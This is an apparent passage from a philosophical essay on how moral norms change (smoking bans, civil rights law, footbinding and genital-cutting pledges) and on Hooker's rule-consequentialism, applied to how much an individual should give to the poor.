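Smoking bans come closer to that. Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in March 2004. In surveys by the psychologist Geoffrey Fong and colleagues, support for a total ban in pubs rose among Irish smokers from 13 percent before the law to 46 percent afterwards, so many of the people the ban inconvenienced changed their minds within about a year. But most Irish adults did not smoke, so the ban may never have gone against majority opinion. Evidence that other people's smoke is harmful had also been accumulating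 for decades. According to *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, laws can speed up a change in norms but also result from changing attitudes and growing social pressure.

The same is true of much American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 required restaurants and hotels to serve customers of every race. A white restaurant owner in the South willing to serve Black customers might have feared losing white ones to a competitor, and the law reduced that risk by binding the competitor too. Pluralistic ignorance probably also played a part. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Hubert O'Gorman's finding that, in 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for segregation. But opinion had been moving long before the Act. The share of white Americans who told pollsters that Black and white children should attend the same schools rose from about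 30 percent in 1942 to over 60 percent in 1963. Protests and court rulings were also changing what people saw and expected.

The 1967 ruling on interracial marriage went much further ahead of public opinion than advocates of gradual tightening would advise. A year later, 20 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94 percent did. Approval had been rising before the ruling, and younger people with different views were replacing older ones, so we can't tell how much of the change the law caused. Still, most people rejected the rule at first, and nearly everyone later accepted it. The rule was also easy to follow because it required opponents only to leave other couples alone, an advantage that a code requiring people to give away money doesn't have.

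### Groups that keep a stricter code

A strict rule can also survive without majority support if a minority keeps it among themselves. In the early 1990s, the economist Laurence Iannaccone tried to explain why churches with demanding and even bizarre rules often thrive. Church members together produce much of what they value, such as lively services and help in hard times, so each can benefit from the others' efforts while doing little. Devotion is hard to measure, but a church can require distinctive clothing or forbid alcohol, and people who are only mildly interested will leave or never join.

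Suppose a church has five devoted members who each put in 10 hours a week and five half-hearted ones who each put in 2. If everyone gets a benefit equal to the average number of hours, that benefit is 6. The half-hearted members could get only 5 elsewhere, so they stay. The church then introduces a strict dress code, which is a burden of 3 to the devoted members and 5 to the others, who spend more time among outsiders. The half-hearted members would now get only 1, so they leave. The average rises to 10, and the devoted members each get 7 after subtracting the burden, up from 6. A half-hearted member who came back would get less than 4, which is still below the 5 available elsewhere.

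The dress code works because some people won't accept it, though it does nobody any good in itself. Iannaccone applied the same reasoning to communes, fraternities and political parties, and it may apply in a milder form to people who pledge 10 percent of their income.

This is an exception to the claim that divergent codes fail, but a society cannot copy it because it can't send its half-hearted members elsewhere. Even a church has less power to select its members when most of them were born into it. A strict group might still act as the committed minority that tips everyone else toward its code. But the confederates in Centola's experiment mixed with the other participants in every round, and a group that keeps apart from its neighbours loses some of that influence.

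### Footbinding and female genital cutting

The end of footbinding in China is perhaps the most impressive case of a small group changing a whole society's practice. For about a thousand years, families bound their daughters' feet from the age of about six, which crippled the girls and killed some. Government bans in 1665 and 1847 failed completely. Yet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and to zero by 1919, according to *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996).

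Mackie argues that footbinding was a convention that trapped parents. A family that stopped alone would have made its daughter unmarriageable, so even parents who hated footbinding continued it. Reformers publicised the harm and pointed out that no other country bound girls' feet. They also founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. One of these societies, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members.

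The second promise was the important one. Suppose that in a district of 100 families, a family does better to leave its daughters' feet unbound once 40 others have done so. Even 20 families might be better off if they all stopped together, because their sons and daughters could marry one another. Each would be tempted to bind a daughter's feet to give her a wider choice of husbands, but a family that broke a public promise would lose its honour. As the group grew and the campaign made footbinding less attractive, fewer families would have to stop before the rest followed.

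The anthropologist Hill Gates offered a different explanation. The people she surveyed almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. The practice had been most common where girls did work they could do sitting down, such as making textiles at home, and Gates thought it declined when cheap factory goods destroyed that work. Mackie replied that the two accounts are compatible, since the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly through the example of the elite. But if Gates is right about the countryside, the pledges may have mattered much less there than in the cities.

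Mackie thought that female genital cutting in Africa was the same kind of trap and that pledges could end it too. He later learned that villagers in Malicounda, Senegal, had devised such a pledge without knowing of his work, and that nearby villages were following them. Development agencies have since spent millions of dollars on programmes that lead up to families publicly pledging to stop.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, tested the idea behind these programmes. Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to a family, cutting a daughter does harm worth 2, and children can marry only into families with the same practice. If 70 percent of families cut, a family that cuts can expect 7 − 2 = 5 and one that does not can expect 3, so the others take up the practice. If 50 percent cut, a family that cuts can expect 3 and one that does not can expect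 5, so the practice dies out. The tipping point is 60 percent. Once a community settles, either all families cut or none do.

The researchers estimated how common cutting was among about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Because parents may not answer such questions truthfully, the researchers relied on a question in the girls' routine medical examination and on photographs of their feet, since families there use henna when a girl is cut. In one community, all the girls had been cut. In the other 44, some had and some had not, so families who cut their daughters evidently lived among families who did not. The rates in these communities varied smoothly from low to high. A test of 2,260 adults' unspoken attitudes also found no split into two groups.

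Efferson and colleagues do not claim that marriage prospects are irrelevant, and some families in every community said they would refuse a match because of the other family's practice. Their evidence counts strongly against a trap that holds a whole community at once, but less against the broader idea that families influence one another. In Granovetter's model, if ten families had thresholds of 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9, five would stop and five would continue, even though seven of the ten base their decision on what the others do.

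According to the University of Zurich's summary of the research, a public declaration against cutting may only gather the families who were already inclined to stop, with little effect on the rest. In that case reformers would have to change minds family by family. Kudo suspects that minds changed this way in Burkina Faso, where cutting has declined since the government began to oppose it. People there are now much more averse to cutting than people in Mali, although the two countries had very similar rates among those born before the campaign.

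### Waiting for others and opposing the rule

A reformer proposing an unpopular rule could ask people whether they would want it if everyone else followed it. Those who say yes are waiting for others, and a poll or a public pledge may be enough to move them. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of Somali students in which 60 percent of the women thought that genital cutting should end, while 66 percent planned to have it done to their daughters. At least a quarter of the women surveyed must therefore have wanted the practice to end and still planned it for their daughters.

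People who say no oppose the rule itself, and an accurate poll would only tell them that they are in the majority. Most of the best evidence for rapid change concerns people who already favoured the change and were waiting for others. The Saudi men already approved of women working, and the students in Andreoni's experiment had all come to prefer green. The Irish smokers and the Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage are better examples of people who opposed a rule and later accepted it, but in those cases it is hardest to say what changed their minds.

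Famous successes also make reformers seem to win more often than they do. Suppose that 100 campaigns try to establish moral rules that most people oppose, and five succeed. Historians write about the five, and perhaps about one spectacular failure, while the other 94 leave little trace. A reader who counted the cases in history books would conclude that such campaigns usually succeed. The experiments avoid this mistake because the researchers counted the groups that did not change, but the researchers also chose the penalties and the size of the minority. To find out how often unpopular moral rules take hold, someone would have to list campaigns as they began and follow all of them.

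## Judging acts by the best code for general acceptance

A woman who thinks everyone should give away half their income has to decide how much to give this year, long before any campaign for such a rule could succeed. Under rule-consequentialism, how much she must give depends on which code would have the best consequences if it were generally accepted, because an act is wrong if that code forbids it. If the code requires a tenth, she does nothing wrong by giving a tenth, even though half would do more good. If she gives nothing, she acts wrongly, even if nobody around her gives either.

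Act-consequentialism, its main rival, says an act is wrong if some other available act would have done more good. Few act-consequentialists want people to calculate the results of every act, for much the same reasons that Kaplow and Shavell gave against relying on the Golden Rule alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them recommend following familiar rules in daily life. The two theories still disagree about someone who does slightly more good by breaking a promise than by keeping it. An act-consequentialist has to say she acted rightly, even if she has a bad habit of breaking promises, while a rule-consequentialist says she acted wrongly if the best code forbids the breach.

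### From Brandt to Hooker

Like John Austin in 1832, the American philosopher Richard Brandt asked in 1959 what would happen if people complied with a rule. He later asked what would happen if they accepted it, and from 1963 he also counted the effort of teaching it. In one formulation, he judged an act by the code that would be best for the agent's own society.

Brad Hooker, of the University of Reading, gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). According to Julia Driver's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hooker judges each possible code by the well-being it would be expected to produce if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in every generation, internalised it. He gives some priority to the worst off and subtracts the burdens of getting people to internalise the code. An act is wrong if and only if the code with the highest expected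 total forbids it. If several codes tie for the highest total, the one closest to conventional morality applies.

Hooker weights each possible outcome by its probability on the available evidence, as Becker did with fines. He uses expected rather than actual value because it is unfair to blame people for following rules whose bad effects they could not have foreseen. He judges a code by the effects of people internalising it rather than complying with it, because a code also affects people in ways that don't depend on what anyone does. For example, people may feel safer knowing that their neighbours have consciences.

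Hooker takes "overwhelming majority" to mean about 90 percent, in every social class as well as overall. If everybody accepted the code and always followed it, rules about punishment would have no use and teaching them would waste effort, so a code chosen for that world would have no rules for dealing with thieves. Hooker wants a figure close enough to 100 percent that the rules are still meant for everyone, but low enough to leave a substantial number of people who reject them.

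The tie-break favours conventional morality because social changes tend to have unexpected effects, usually bad ones, and larger changes leave more room for them. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, admit that comparing codes takes an enormous amount of guesswork and that several codes may tie for best. If many do, the choice among them will depend heavily on existing morality.

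None of this explains why a code that may not exist anywhere should determine what a real person ought to do. Hooker's main argument is that his theory fits our considered convictions, such as those against killing and stealing, and gives them a single impartial justification. This will not persuade someone who agrees with Singer that most people's convictions about giving are far too lenient, because a theory that fits those convictions would also be too lenient. Other philosophers argue that people choosing rules under fair conditions would choose this code.

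### The cost of teaching a rule

Hooker assumes that children start out caring mainly about themselves and a few others, and that each rule takes some effort to learn. A more complicated or demanding code may therefore be the worse choice even if it does more good once people have internalised it. The numbers in the following comparison of two rules about giving are invented, and each covers one generation.

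| | Give a tenth | Give half |
|---|---|---|
| Value once 90% have internalised the rule | 40 | 100 |
| Cost of teaching it | 10 | 85 |
| Net value | 30 | 15 |

The stricter rule does far more good once people follow it, but less good overall after subtracting the effort of teaching it and the distress of learning it. It would do more good overall only if the burden of teaching it were less than 70.

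The argument also depends on the burden of teaching a rule recurring in every generation. Hooker and Fletcher say it must recur because each generation of infants is about as selfish as the last. If a society bore the burden of 85 only once, and parents then passed the rule on without effort, ten generations of giving half would be worth 915, compared with 390 for giving a tenth.

Hooker's own rule requires people to help those in greater need, even if their sacrifices add up to something significant over a lifetime. Suppose a comfortable woman receives an appeal for £50 every week. If she considered each appeal separately, she could never refuse, because another £50 would hardly affect her. Hooker adds up everything she has given and lets her stop when the total is significant. He accepts that "significant" is vague, but says it does not mean giving up all her personal projects or close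 relationships. The woman who gives half her income probably does more than this rule requires.

Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, doubts that the effort of teaching a code limits its demands as much as Hooker thinks. Novice Buddhists learn an impersonal ethics based on the belief that no enduring self exists. People have also learned to accept human sacrifice, witch hunts and suicide attacks, and teaching them may not have taken much effort beyond starting early. These examples show that people's moral views are flexible. But witch hunts demanded little of the witch-hunters, and few people become suicide attackers, so most of the examples do not show that a society could easily teach nine people in ten to make large sacrifices.

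Sauchelli also asks why the difficulty of learning a rule should explain what people may do. Suppose a man spends 15 minutes counting blades of grass when he could have helped his neighbours. It seems odd to say that this is permissible because teaching people not to do it would be too hard. Sauchelli considers counting only difficulties that come from human nature, meaning traits most people have because of evolution. But some people's natural aggression also makes a rule against violence harder to teach, and that seems a poor reason for a more lenient rule. He concludes that the theory may be more demanding than its defenders expect, but does not think this counts heavily against it.

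### Whose resistance counts

The costs in Hooker's formula are those of teaching children who have not yet learned any moral code. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he explicitly leaves out the cost of getting people to give up rules they already hold. Adults who were taught that women should be subservient to men might find it painful to accept a code of equality, but Hooker thinks that unjustified rules should not gain any weight from people having internalised them. He also wants one answer for all societies. Establishing a non-racist code in the 1960s would have been harder in Mississippi than in Michigan, but he does not think that racism was any less wrong there.

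For Hooker, then, most adults' dislike of a rule counts for very little by itself. When only 20 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, his formula would have left out the discomfort of changing the others' minds, because children who have not learned a prejudice don't have to unlearn it. Resistance to giving away half one's income would count to the extent that children would resist it too. In the extension of Kaplow and Shavell's model, guilt was harder to teach the further a rule was from existing feeling. Hooker would count only the part of that distance that does not come from upbringing.

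A poll of adults cannot show how much of their resistance to a rule comes from human nature and how much from upbringing. If people in societies with very different traditions all find the rule hard to accept, human nature is a likely reason, and the rule would probably be hard to teach. If resistance is strong in one society and weak in another, upbringing is the more likely reason. Majority feeling can also break a tie between codes, but only where conventional morality reflects it.

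Some rule-consequentialists do take people's existing feelings into account. *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* (1993) notes that Brandt described moral teachers as starting from our current situation, so he seems to have counted the burdens of establishing a new code. Leonard Kahn, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller have defended versions in which the right code can differ between societies. These versions give majority feeling more influence, but they risk excusing people who hold their prejudices firmly enough.

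Hooker's version has its own difficulty because someone has to teach the code to children. If the teachers already hold the ideal code, he has to explain how they came to hold it. If they don't, they will have to teach rules that conflict with their own convictions, which is also a drawback. One possible answer is that the formula compares societies in which each code is already established and parents are passing it on. That makes the comparison coherent but leaves open how to get from the present code to the ideal one.

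### What it means to internalise a rule

According to Brandt, someone who has adopted a moral code wants to follow it for its own sake, feels guilty when she breaks it, disapproves of others who break it, and thinks these feelings are justified. Paulson (2024), in *Internalizing rules*, objects that such lists describe the signs of internalisation without explaining what it is. He argues that it is the process by which a learner takes over the teacher's job. Two- and three-year-olds often repeat an adult's instructions aloud while ignoring them. At four or five, they begin to act on what they say, because they can imagine themselves as the instructor and then switch back to being the pupil. Later they give themselves the instructions silently. The process is complete when they no longer need any instruction, as when a musician can play from a score without working out the notes.

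This account gives a further reason to expect simple rules to do well. A person may learn to recognise stealing at once, but she is unlikely to learn to apply a rule with twenty exceptions that easily. The account also implies that people can partly internalise a rule and still need to remind themselves of it when tempted. So 90 percent acceptance could mean that nine people in ten always accept the rule, or that everyone accepts it nine times in ten. The first society would mainly need protection from a few hardened offenders, while the second would need ways to forgive lapses.

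### Why 90 percent?

Michael Ridge objected that something as important as morality should not depend on an arbitrary level of acceptance. He proposed a variable-rate version, which judges a code by its average expected value over every level of acceptance from nobody to everybody. Hooker and Fletcher reply that one extreme result can distort an average. In their example, code A is worth 100 whether 1, 50 or 100 percent of people accept it. Code B is worth 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 at the other two levels. B's average is 101, so Ridge's version chooses B, although A is better unless everyone accepts the code.

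They concede that their reasons for choosing 90 percent do not rule out nearby figures, but think this matters little if the resulting rules are plausible. The reply is fair if 85 and 95 percent would lead to the same rules. But if a rule about self-defence or charity changed between those figures, the choice of number would decide whether some acts were wrong.

The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, suggests a third version. Parents can influence how many children accept a code, for instance by teaching it more harshly, but beyond some point the extra effort does more harm than good. She would therefore compare codes at the level of acceptance where each does best. A code that does best at 75 percent acceptance may be better at that level than its rival is at any level, even if the rival would be the better of the two at full acceptance.

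Smith then argues that all three versions fail, including her own, because the value of a code depends partly on what people who reject it do instead. Her example compares two codes for a pair of people, one of whom accepts whichever code is chosen. Following the first code produces 100 units of good, and following the second produces 90. The second code requires what a selfish person would do anyway. A rejecter loses 5 units from guilt, and 25 from the disapproval of others if they can see the breach.

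| What the rejecter does | Total under the first code | Total under the second code |
|---|---|---|
| Acts selfishly | 160 | 175 |
| Follows the prevailing morality | 80 | 70 |

The second code is better if rejecters are selfish, and the first is better if they follow the old morality. Smith thinks theorists cannot reliably predict which they will do and have no good reason to stipulate one answer.

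The problem is smaller when few people reject the code. If nine out of ten people accept it, the first code beats the second by 960 to 895 when the rejecter is selfish, and by 880 to 790 when he follows the old morality. But if following the first code did only 92 worth of good, the ranking would again depend on the rejecter. So at 90 percent acceptance, people should be able to compare very different codes despite uncertainty about rejecters, but they may not be able to choose between similar ones.

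Some recent defenders avoid choosing a percentage. Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller ask which code would have the best results if people taught it to everyone, given that some pupils will learn it badly or not at all. Paulson argues that his account of internalisation supports this approach, because internalising a rule consists largely of teaching it to oneself. *Acceptance based or teaching based rule consequentialism* (2025) concludes that teaching-based versions are no better overall. They remove the arbitrary percentage, but anyone using them must still predict how many people will reject the code and what those people will do.

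### Does the theory collapse into act-consequentialism?

Suppose stealing would do some good in a particular case. A rule against stealing except in cases like this one would then seem better than a simple rule against stealing. If the same reasoning applied to every case, the best code would require whatever act had the best results, and the theory would differ from act-consequentialism only in being more complicated.

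Hooker replies that this reasoning covers only what happens when people follow the amended rule correctly. A long list of exceptions would be hard to teach and easy for people to bend in their own favour, as Kaplow and Shavell also argued. Hooker adds that people would know their neighbours might bend the exceptions, and would worry about their property. He rejects a code with the single rule "Maximise the good" for a similar reason. People would come to expect others to steal, or even kill, whenever it seemed best, and would stop trusting one another.

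The reply works if the critic assumes that people would apply a complicated rule perfectly, which Hooker has no reason to grant. But it invites the opposite complaint, that if the good consequences of a rule are the whole reason for having it, following the rule when breaking it would do more good looks incoherent. Hooker answers that his theory claims only that we should select rules by their consequences and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim commits anyone to maximising the good in every act. His followers may just want to act in ways they can justify impartially. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* treats the problem as serious but not fatal, and recommends comparing the theory as a whole with its rivals. Hooker's answer is less convincing for those rule-consequentialists who start from the belief that we should judge everything by its consequences.

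In her review, Driver also doubts that the theory has much practical advantage. Act-consequentialists can adopt rules of thumb, and some of their theories leave room for special concern for friends and family. She expects Hooker's version to appeal mostly to people who feel strongly that some acts are wrong even when they would do a little more good.

### Rules that go badly when few people follow them

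The ideal-world objection is that rules chosen for a society where nearly everyone accepts them may do harm where fewer people do. Derek Parfit's example is pacifism, which has good results if everyone is a pacifist and terrible ones if some people are aggressive. Hooker's 90 percent figure avoids this problem, because a code for a society where one person in ten rejects the rules would have to allow self-defence. The objection still applies in some cases, since far fewer than 90 percent of people may actually accept a rule.

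Hooker imagines ten people on the deck of a ship and ten in the sea. If everyone on deck throws one lifejacket, all ten swimmers survive. But suppose only one person throws one and the others just watch. A rule requiring one lifejacket each would let her stop there while nine people drown. Hooker answers that the ideal code also contains a rule to prevent disaster, even when this means breaking other rules, so she must keep throwing. The same rule allows a person to lie to a murderer looking for his victim.

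The disaster clause does not turn the theory into act-consequentialism, because it applies only when the stakes are very large. It doesn't allow someone to lie whenever lying would do slightly more good. Hooker also does not require people to go beyond a significant total sacrifice to prevent disasters. Driver doubts that this limit fits our convictions. She imagines Molly, who could save hundreds of children from going blind by giving away her entire fortune. Hooker would apparently not require her to give it all away, though he could still require a significant amount. But the clause works best in emergencies that one person can deal with at little sacrifice, unlike global poverty.

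Other critics complain that "disaster" is vague. Fiona Woollard has argued that this does not weaken the theory. Christopher Woodard suggests treating the clause as marking the point where the ordinary reason to prevent harm outweighs other moral reasons, rather than as a separate rule. Neither proposal specifies exactly where that point lies, but a theory that used moral reasons without any such rule would have the same problem.

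Smaller losses need a different answer. Suppose neighbours used to walk around a shared lawn to protect the grass, but now all except one cut across it, and the grass is dead. She loses a minute a day for nothing by walking around, but a dead lawn is not a disaster. Hooker and Fletcher say the ideal code would not require self-denying restraint towards people who refuse to show the same restraint, so she may cut across too.

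Smith finds a problem with rules that depend in this way on what others do. In her example, three factories stand on a river that stays healthy if at most one of them discharges waste into it. Burning the waste costs more. The code requires each owner to burn if exactly one of the others is discharging, and otherwise to discharge. If all three discharge, they are all obeying the code, because no owner could save the river alone. They are also all obeying it if two burn and one discharges. The river is polluted in the first case and healthy in the second, so the value of everyone's accepting the code is indeterminate.

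Laws that have several equilibria raise the same difficulty. Hooker's formula uses expected value, so he could try to estimate how likely each pattern is, but the estimate would depend on how the owners behaved before they adopted the code. A rule that named which factory could discharge each month would avoid the problem here, but a code for everyone everywhere cannot contain such detailed local arrangements.

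Ridge would include more rules of this kind, with different duties for different levels of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher object that such a code would probably require enormous sacrifices from anyone living where almost nobody accepts good rules about helping others, and our own world may be like that. They think this is too demanding to be plausible, though Singer would presumably not see that as an objection.

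### The ideal code and the code within reach

The best code in Hooker's sense may not be the best code for a reformer to promote. In the earlier comparison, a rule of giving a tenth was worth 30 per generation after teaching costs. Suppose that people now give only when a neighbour asks, a custom worth 5 per generation. A campaign to persuade today's adults to adopt and teach the rule of a tenth would cost 60 whether or not it succeeded, and its chance of success is one in four. A campaign for a rule of giving 3 percent, which is worth 15, would cost 10 and succeed nine times in ten.

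| | Give a tenth | Give 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per generation over present custom, if adopted | 25 | 10 |
| Chance that the campaign succeeds | 25% | 90% |
| Expected gain per generation | 6.25 | 9 |
| One-off cost of the campaign | 60 | 10 |
| Generation in which the campaign pays for itself | 10th | 2nd |

If the reformer can run only one campaign, she should choose 3 percent, however far ahead she looks. Hooker's formula ignores both the cost of the campaign and its chance of success, so it still favours 10 percent. By Hooker's standard, then, a man who gives 3 percent acts wrongly, even though he fully complies with the best code his society could realistically adopt. On a version that starts from people's present beliefs, as Brandt's seems to, he may be doing all he should. The verdicts differ because Hooker's version evaluates codes for children with no moral views, while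 the other evaluates codes for the society the man lives in.

The two codes can also contain different kinds of rules. An ideal code would have little use for the Chinese families' pledge not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. In a society where almost nobody bound girls' feet, the pledge would achieve almost nothing and would be cruel to the few women whose feet had been bound. A reachable code in the 1890s needed the pledge. Hooker could say that his disaster clause required families to join, but they had to learn from the society around them, not from the clause, that a marriage pledge would work.

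## How one person should act under a code she thinks mistaken

Anna earns £60,000 a year after tax. She thinks affluent people, herself included, should give half their income to people in extreme poverty. Nobody around her agrees. People in her society who give nothing feel no guilt and aren't blamed. She has to decide how much to give, what rule to campaign for, whom to blame, and how much to tell people about her reasons. These are separate choices, so she could give half her income, campaign for a rule of giving a tenth, and blame nobody.

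### How much to give

To an act-consequentialist, the existing code has no authority over Anna. It is a fact about the world, like the price of malaria nets, that affects what her acts will achieve. *Consequentialism and Its Demands* (Miklós and Tanyi 2024) describes the theory as requiring people to keep giving until a further gift would burden them as much as it would benefit others. For Anna, that point may lie well beyond half. Her neighbours give nothing, which also leaves more for her to do.

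However, she should also take her own limits into account. If giving half her income would exhaust her after three years, and she then gave nothing, she would give one and a half years' income in total. Giving a quarter for thirty years would come to seven and a half. Her example also affects what others give. If she gives half and this leads two colleagues on the same salary to give 5 percent each, their gifts add a fifth to hers. If it instead persuades three colleagues that charity is only for saints, and they give nothing when each would have given a tenth, the loss is three fifths of her gift. She should still give in the second case, but she has a reason to keep quiet about how much.

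Sidgwick (1907), in *Methods of Ethics*, thought that a utilitarian should support common morality in general while correcting it in detail. He treated corrections that conflict with an accepted rule very differently from those that add a stricter one. Suppose Anna has promised her sister £10,000 towards a house and now thinks a clinic would make better use of the money. If she breaks the promise, her family may shun her, which would hurt her and leave her less able to do good. Other people are more likely to copy the breach than the reasoning behind it, because, as Sidgwick put it, "it is easier to pull down than to build up". They may also lose some respect for other rules. Anna herself may find it easier to break the next promise, perhaps for a worse reason. Sidgwick weighed these harms against the value of showing people that someone will act on principle against public opinion, though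 they will hardly believe Anna is doing so if the breach also suits her.

Giving away half of her own money has none of these drawbacks, because it breaks no rule that her neighbours accept. Sidgwick thinks that someone who adds a rule of this kind is only interpreting more strictly a duty of benevolence that common morality leaves vague. It may still make her social life slightly harder. In Joseph Walker's interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (2023), Singer recalls that when he and his wife stopped eating meat, the main difficulty was explaining themselves to friends, some of whom thought they were cranks.

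Anna cannot repeat the whole calculation every time she receives an appeal. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished intuitive thinking, in which people follow fairly simple rules they have learned, from critical thinking, in which they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those rules and settle conflicts between them. Anna might think critically once a year, set up a monthly payment of £2,500, and then decline other appeals without reconsidering the amount. Hare imagined an archangel who could do without everyday rules because it had unlimited knowledge and no selfish bias. Anna needs such rules because, when she wants a new car, she will probably persuade herself that skipping a payment is justified.

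Most people learn their everyday rules from the code around them, but Anna has to train herself in this one. Sidgwick observed that people find it much easier to keep a rule their society shares than one they made themselves, because other people's approval sustains their own.

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone can treat a rule as binding while also seeing it as a useful device. Miklós and Tanyi think people can, as long as they step back to assess their rules only occasionally. They compare such people to judges, who set aside their personal views in court, but admit that the comparison is imperfect because judges do not usually use one set of views to assess the other. The monthly payment is an easy case, since Anna's rule and her theory agree. It would be harder for her to go on feeling bound by the promise to her sister while believing that breaking it would do more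 good.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) allowed that a person can act wrongly because she has the best motives. He imagined a mother, Clare, who saves her own child instead of several strangers. If consequentialism is true, she acts wrongly. But she acts out of love for her child, and it would be worse overall if she did not have that love. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing. Likewise, Anna may spend £1,000 on her daughter's violin lessons, knowing that the money would do more good elsewhere, and have no reason to become a parent who wouldn't. The excuse covers only motives that she could not lose without making things worse, so it would be hard to apply to buying a new car.

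### When other people do not give

Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that Anna owes no more when others fail to give. He saw helping others as a shared task in which nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. In the following example, 100 people have equal incomes, and a tenth of their combined income would meet the whole need.

| Share of people who give | What each giver must give to meet the whole need | Most that Murphy requires of each | Need unmet if givers stop there |
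|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | None |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | Half |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | Four fifths |

If everyone in the example gave half, they would raise five times what was needed. So when Anna says that affluent people should give half, she must mean while most others give little or nothing. Murphy would let her stop at a tenth. Hooker's formula, which is also based on an imagined society where most people do their part, would probably require less than half too.

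In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer considered a similar argument, that if £5 from everyone in his position would relieve a famine in Bengal, nobody has to give more than £5. He replied that this would follow only if everyone were going to give £5. Murphy avoids this mistake, since he knows that most people will not give. He claims that it would be unfair to require the others to give more to cover the shortfall.

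Anna can fairly complain about neighbours who do nothing. But if she stops at a tenth, the poor bear the loss, and they have not shirked. In Hooker's lifejacket example, Murphy's principle seems to let the only helper throw one jacket and stop. As Miklós and Tanyi note, unfairness and demandingness are separate issues, so his principle also does not guarantee that morality will be undemanding. If the need were five times as great, everyone's fair share would rise from a tenth to half.

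A follower of Immanuel Kant may deny that it matters at all whether others accept a moral code. On this view, a promise binds even in a town full of promise-breakers. Kant asked whether a person could will the principle she acts on as a universal law, and the answer does not depend on what her neighbours think. He held that everyone has a duty to help others but left people some latitude over how much. A Kantian might therefore think that Anna does more than she must by giving half, but that local custom would not excuse her for giving nothing.

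Views based on rights can also disregard custom, with very different results. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries help to uphold international rules that foreseeably keep other people poor. Anna would then owe something closer to compensation than to charity, and her neighbours' indifference would not cancel it. Robert Nozick, who thought people have very strong rights to what they justly acquire, would deny that the poor have a right to Anna's money, even if everyone around her believed in giving half.

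### Leaving demanding duties to institutions

A tax could spare Anna much of this. In the example of 100 people, a levy of 10 percent on everyone would raise as much as 20 volunteers giving half. Miklós and Tanyi base a general answer to demandingness on this idea, which they call institutional consequentialism. They argue that people should design institutions to produce the best results. In daily life, individuals should normally follow ordinary moral rules and the duties of their roles, while helping to set up and maintain those institutions. A tax spreads the burden and assures each person that others are paying too. It also means that someone whose employer deducts her contribution from her salary does not have to decide several times a day which appeal to answer.

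Murphy objected that theories of this kind perversely require people to support institutions that fight poverty without requiring them to fight poverty themselves. Miklós and Tanyi reply that they judge institutions and individual acts by the same standard. In their view, the right act for Anna is still the one with the best consequences. But people who aim directly at the best consequences often fail to achieve them, partly because they cannot coordinate with one another, so she should not usually decide what to do by working out what would be best.

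But Anna's society has no such tax, and the few people who campaign for one would bear the burden of a reform that benefits everybody. Miklós and Tanyi answer that where institutions already work fairly well, reform can proceed in small steps, with many people sharing the work. Where institutions have collapsed, one person's efforts are so unlikely to succeed that she has no duty to make them.

The second part of this answer needs more argument, because a small chance of a large gain can be worth a lot. If £1,000 given to a campaign adds one chance in 10,000 of a tax that raises £100 million for the poor, the expected gain is £10,000. An act-consequentialist would then want Anna to give her half to the campaign, and she would be sacrificing no less.

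Miklós and Tanyi also argue that individuals can do less about global poverty than philosophers often assume. They cite research that a country's development depends more on the quality of its institutions than on foreign aid. Aid can weaken public trust in political institutions and encourage elites to compete for the money, and critics say that charities have drawn health workers away from public services. Still, they accept that some health programmes have succeeded, and that a consequentialist may have to donate to a charity such as the Against Malaria Foundation if there is good evidence that it works. They expect these duties to remain limited, because expanding the programmes enough to make heavy demands on donors would bring back the harmful effects.

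That might be a reason for governments not to multiply aid tenfold, but it hardly applies to Anna's £30,000. Her gift is too small to distort a country's politics, and since few others give, the charity may be able to use the same amount from her every year. The institutional argument gives her good reasons to support reform and to check where her money goes, but much weaker reasons to keep it.

### What to campaign for and whom to blame

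An act-consequentialist judges campaigning by its consequences, like any other act, so the rule Anna promotes need not be the one she follows. Pomona College's teaching handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* quotes Singer's *One World* (2002), where he wrote that if advocating a highly demanding morality leads to worse results than advocating a milder one, we ought to advocate the milder one.

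Walker asked Singer why he had nevertheless called for a complete boycott of meat. Singer replied that he had not found the boycott especially demanding, and that giving is a matter of degree, so nothing makes 10 percent the right figure and 11 percent the wrong one. Opponents of slavery, by contrast, could demand something that would end the evil, and they had many supporters from the start. When any figure is somewhat arbitrary, a campaigner may as well choose a memorable one, and a tenth also has a religious tradition behind it.

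Sidgwick thought that reformers would spend most of their effort on existing rules that people respect in theory but barely enforce. Anna's neighbours, for example, may already praise generosity in general. If so, she could ask them to act on that belief, which is probably easier than persuading them of something new. Sidgwick also warned against attacking an accepted rule too early. A reformer who waits a few years, until people have begun to doubt the rule, may face mild disapproval instead of being excluded.

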